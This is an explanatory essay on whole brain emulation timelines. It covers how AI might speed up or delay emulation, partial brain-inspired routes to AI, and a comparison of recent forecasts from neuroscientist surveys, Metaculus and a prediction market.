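The strongest objection to a late date for emulation is that past trends come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI takes over much of it, dates extrapolated from instrument trends will be too late. Extrapolating the cost per neuron since 1986 gives a $10 billion map of the human brain in 2077. If AGI arrived in 2035 and the memo's timetable were right, the first human emulation would be running by 2037, four decades before the projected date for the map.

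Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process this much. He cites the physical limits on handling tissue, the dozens of interdependent steps in emulation, and the years of hands-on training that some of the skills require.

The memo accepts most of this but still estimates 7 to 20 months, because it assumes that someone will pay to do the physical work in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom thought extra money could fairly easily increase scanning or computing capacity, but would do less to fill gaps in neuroscience. AI might help most with those gaps, by designing better experiments and interpreting the results.

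AI can't make neurons grow much faster, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse could replace some of these experiments. A simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but it may provide 10 to 100 times as much information because it tracks every molecule throughout. Better algorithms could reduce that cost, and AI might be good at finding them.

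A very capable AI might also invent a scanning method nobody has thought of. The memo's author is sceptical, because any method has to extract petabytes of data from a brain at a resolution of about 15 nm, but admits not having looked very hard for alternatives.

Alstott argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* (2014) that most emulation forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies required, and that the rest may contain bottlenecks. The same could be true of the memo's three-step timetable. For example, researchers might scan a human brain and then discover that they had failed to label an important molecule. Since scanning destroys the brain, they would have to start again with another one.

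A large enough budget might bring emulation forward without AGI. The memo's author concedes that spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars, would shift the dates meaningfully, but doesn't expect anyone to provide it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about David Dalrymple's proposal for a fast project. Dalrymple had earlier run the worm project Nemaload. Sandberg took part in the dialogue, which covered whether the difficulty of barcoding neurons would delay the project.

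Some people already forecast emulation from the progress of AI and ignore the instruments. *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, a mailing-list post (Clark, 2025), describes one such forecast, in which brain uploading stops being "science fiction" within a few years. This may not mean a working emulation, because the forecast's next category after "science fiction" is "emerging technology".

None of this supports the argument that instrument trends lead to AI. If emulation arrives early because AI did the research, AI came first. AI might also delay emulation by removing a reason to pay for it. Hanson expected companies to want emulations because they would be cheap workers. If AI is cheaper, the money will have to come from people who want emulations for other purposes, such as medical research or preserving a particular person.

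### Routes that need less than a whole brain

Brain research could still contribute to AI without producing an emulation. Several less ambitious routes depend on different instruments:

| Route | What researchers need | Quantity to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing design principles from circuits | Accurate maps of small pieces of brain, ideally with recordings of the same cells | Cost per proofread neuron |
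| Reverse-engineering how the brain learns | Cell types, chemistry and how synapses change | None of the main trends measures this |
| Training AI on brain recordings | Long recordings of many neurons during behaviour | Neurons recorded × samples per second × hours |
| Building a generic emulation | Maps and recordings pooled from many animals | Cost per brain, and share of neurons recorded |

Borrowing design principles from the brain has the longest history. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to be useful for pattern recognition and AI. Borrowing principles doesn't require a whole brain or a human one, so the cost of imaging a human brain is irrelevant. A cubic millimetre of brain tissue with an accurate wiring map and good recordings of neural activity might be enough, which was part of the reasoning behind MICrONS.

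So far, few major innovations in deep learning have drawn heavily on neuroscience. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* classifies 20 innovations by the strength of their connection to the field. Only two have a strong connection: the original idea of a neural network, from 1958, and convolutional networks, from 1989. Another five have a weak connection, and 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The memo's average estimate is that neuroscience now speeds up AI progress by about 3%, and its most likely value is zero.

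Claude wrote most of that appendix, and people could argue about individual entries. A count of past innovations is also little help in predicting a rare but important discovery. The memo's author considers a 20% chance each decade of a finding that would advance AI by five years. The average gain would be one year per decade, or 10%, and the author thinks even that is generous.

Reverse-engineering goes further than borrowing a few ideas. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* contrasts two kinds of source code for an uploaded mind. One is an enormous list of neurons, with their properties and connections. The other looks like unusually complicated machine-learning software, with learning algorithms a person can read. Its author is more optimistic about the second. But anyone who had those algorithms could probably build an AI from them without scanning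 a particular person, so this route would probably produce AI before an emulation.

Training AI on brain recordings depends most on trends in neural recording. An AI system needs many examples as well as many neurons. Filming a million mouse neurons twice a second produces about 7 billion measurements an hour, but most recordings are short, and few single spikes are visible at that speed. Human data is much scarcer because recording single cells requires surgery.

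A generic emulation would reproduce a typical brain of some species, without any individual's memories or personality. Schons expects the first emulations to be like this, because researchers will have to combine data from many animals to cover every kind of neuron. Combining data makes incomplete recordings more useful, but it also requires several maps, so the cost of later maps matters as well as the cost of the first. Schons thinks the first mouse map might cost a few hundred million dollars and later ones tens of millions, because the microscopes would already be paid for.

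### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts for human emulation differ by more than 70 years:

| Forecasters | When | How many | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists in a survey | August–October 2024 | 312 | Median of about 2125 |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform | October 2025 | 173 | November 2073 |
| Traders in a play-money market | December 2025 | 7 | 38% chance before 2053, if there is no AGI |
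| Schons | 2026 | 1 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of researchers who study the physical basis of memory and people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm in about 2045 and of a mouse in about 2065. The worm date is more than a decade later than the 2029 to 2034 dates that the Allen Institute reported for the fly and zebrafish, even though those animals have far more neurons.

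One reason for the late dates may be doubt about whether structure is enough. The median respondent gave only about a 40% chance that anyone could, even in theory, make a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded to the survey, and 82 of the 312 didn't finish. The survey also predates Google's release of PATHFINDER, which made proofreading much faster.

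The 2073 date comes from Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), which showed a range of 2042 to 2207. In a related question, 41 forecasters estimated that an hour of the first emulation's experience would cost $7,620 to run. This is close to the memo's lowest figure of $8,000, but that may be a coincidence, because computing should be much cheaper by 2073.

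Forecasters agree much more about whether emulation or another form of AGI will come first. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance. Another 88 gave a 1% chance that mind uploading would happen before AGI. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that researchers tend to expect another kind of AGI first.

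The play-money market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* is meant to remove AI from the question. It has only seven traders, so its 38% probability is little more than a few people's opinions. One commenter who had published research on emulation wrote that he used to be much more optimistic about achieving it before AGI.

The Metaculus date is hard to reconcile with the memo's timetable. If AGI arrives by the mid-2040s, as the memo's author expects, and emulation follows within 20 months, emulation will come more than 25 years before 2073. The forecasters may expect AGI later, or think AI will speed up tissue work much less than the memo assumes. They may also doubt that anyone will pay to emulate a human brain once AI can do the same work for less.
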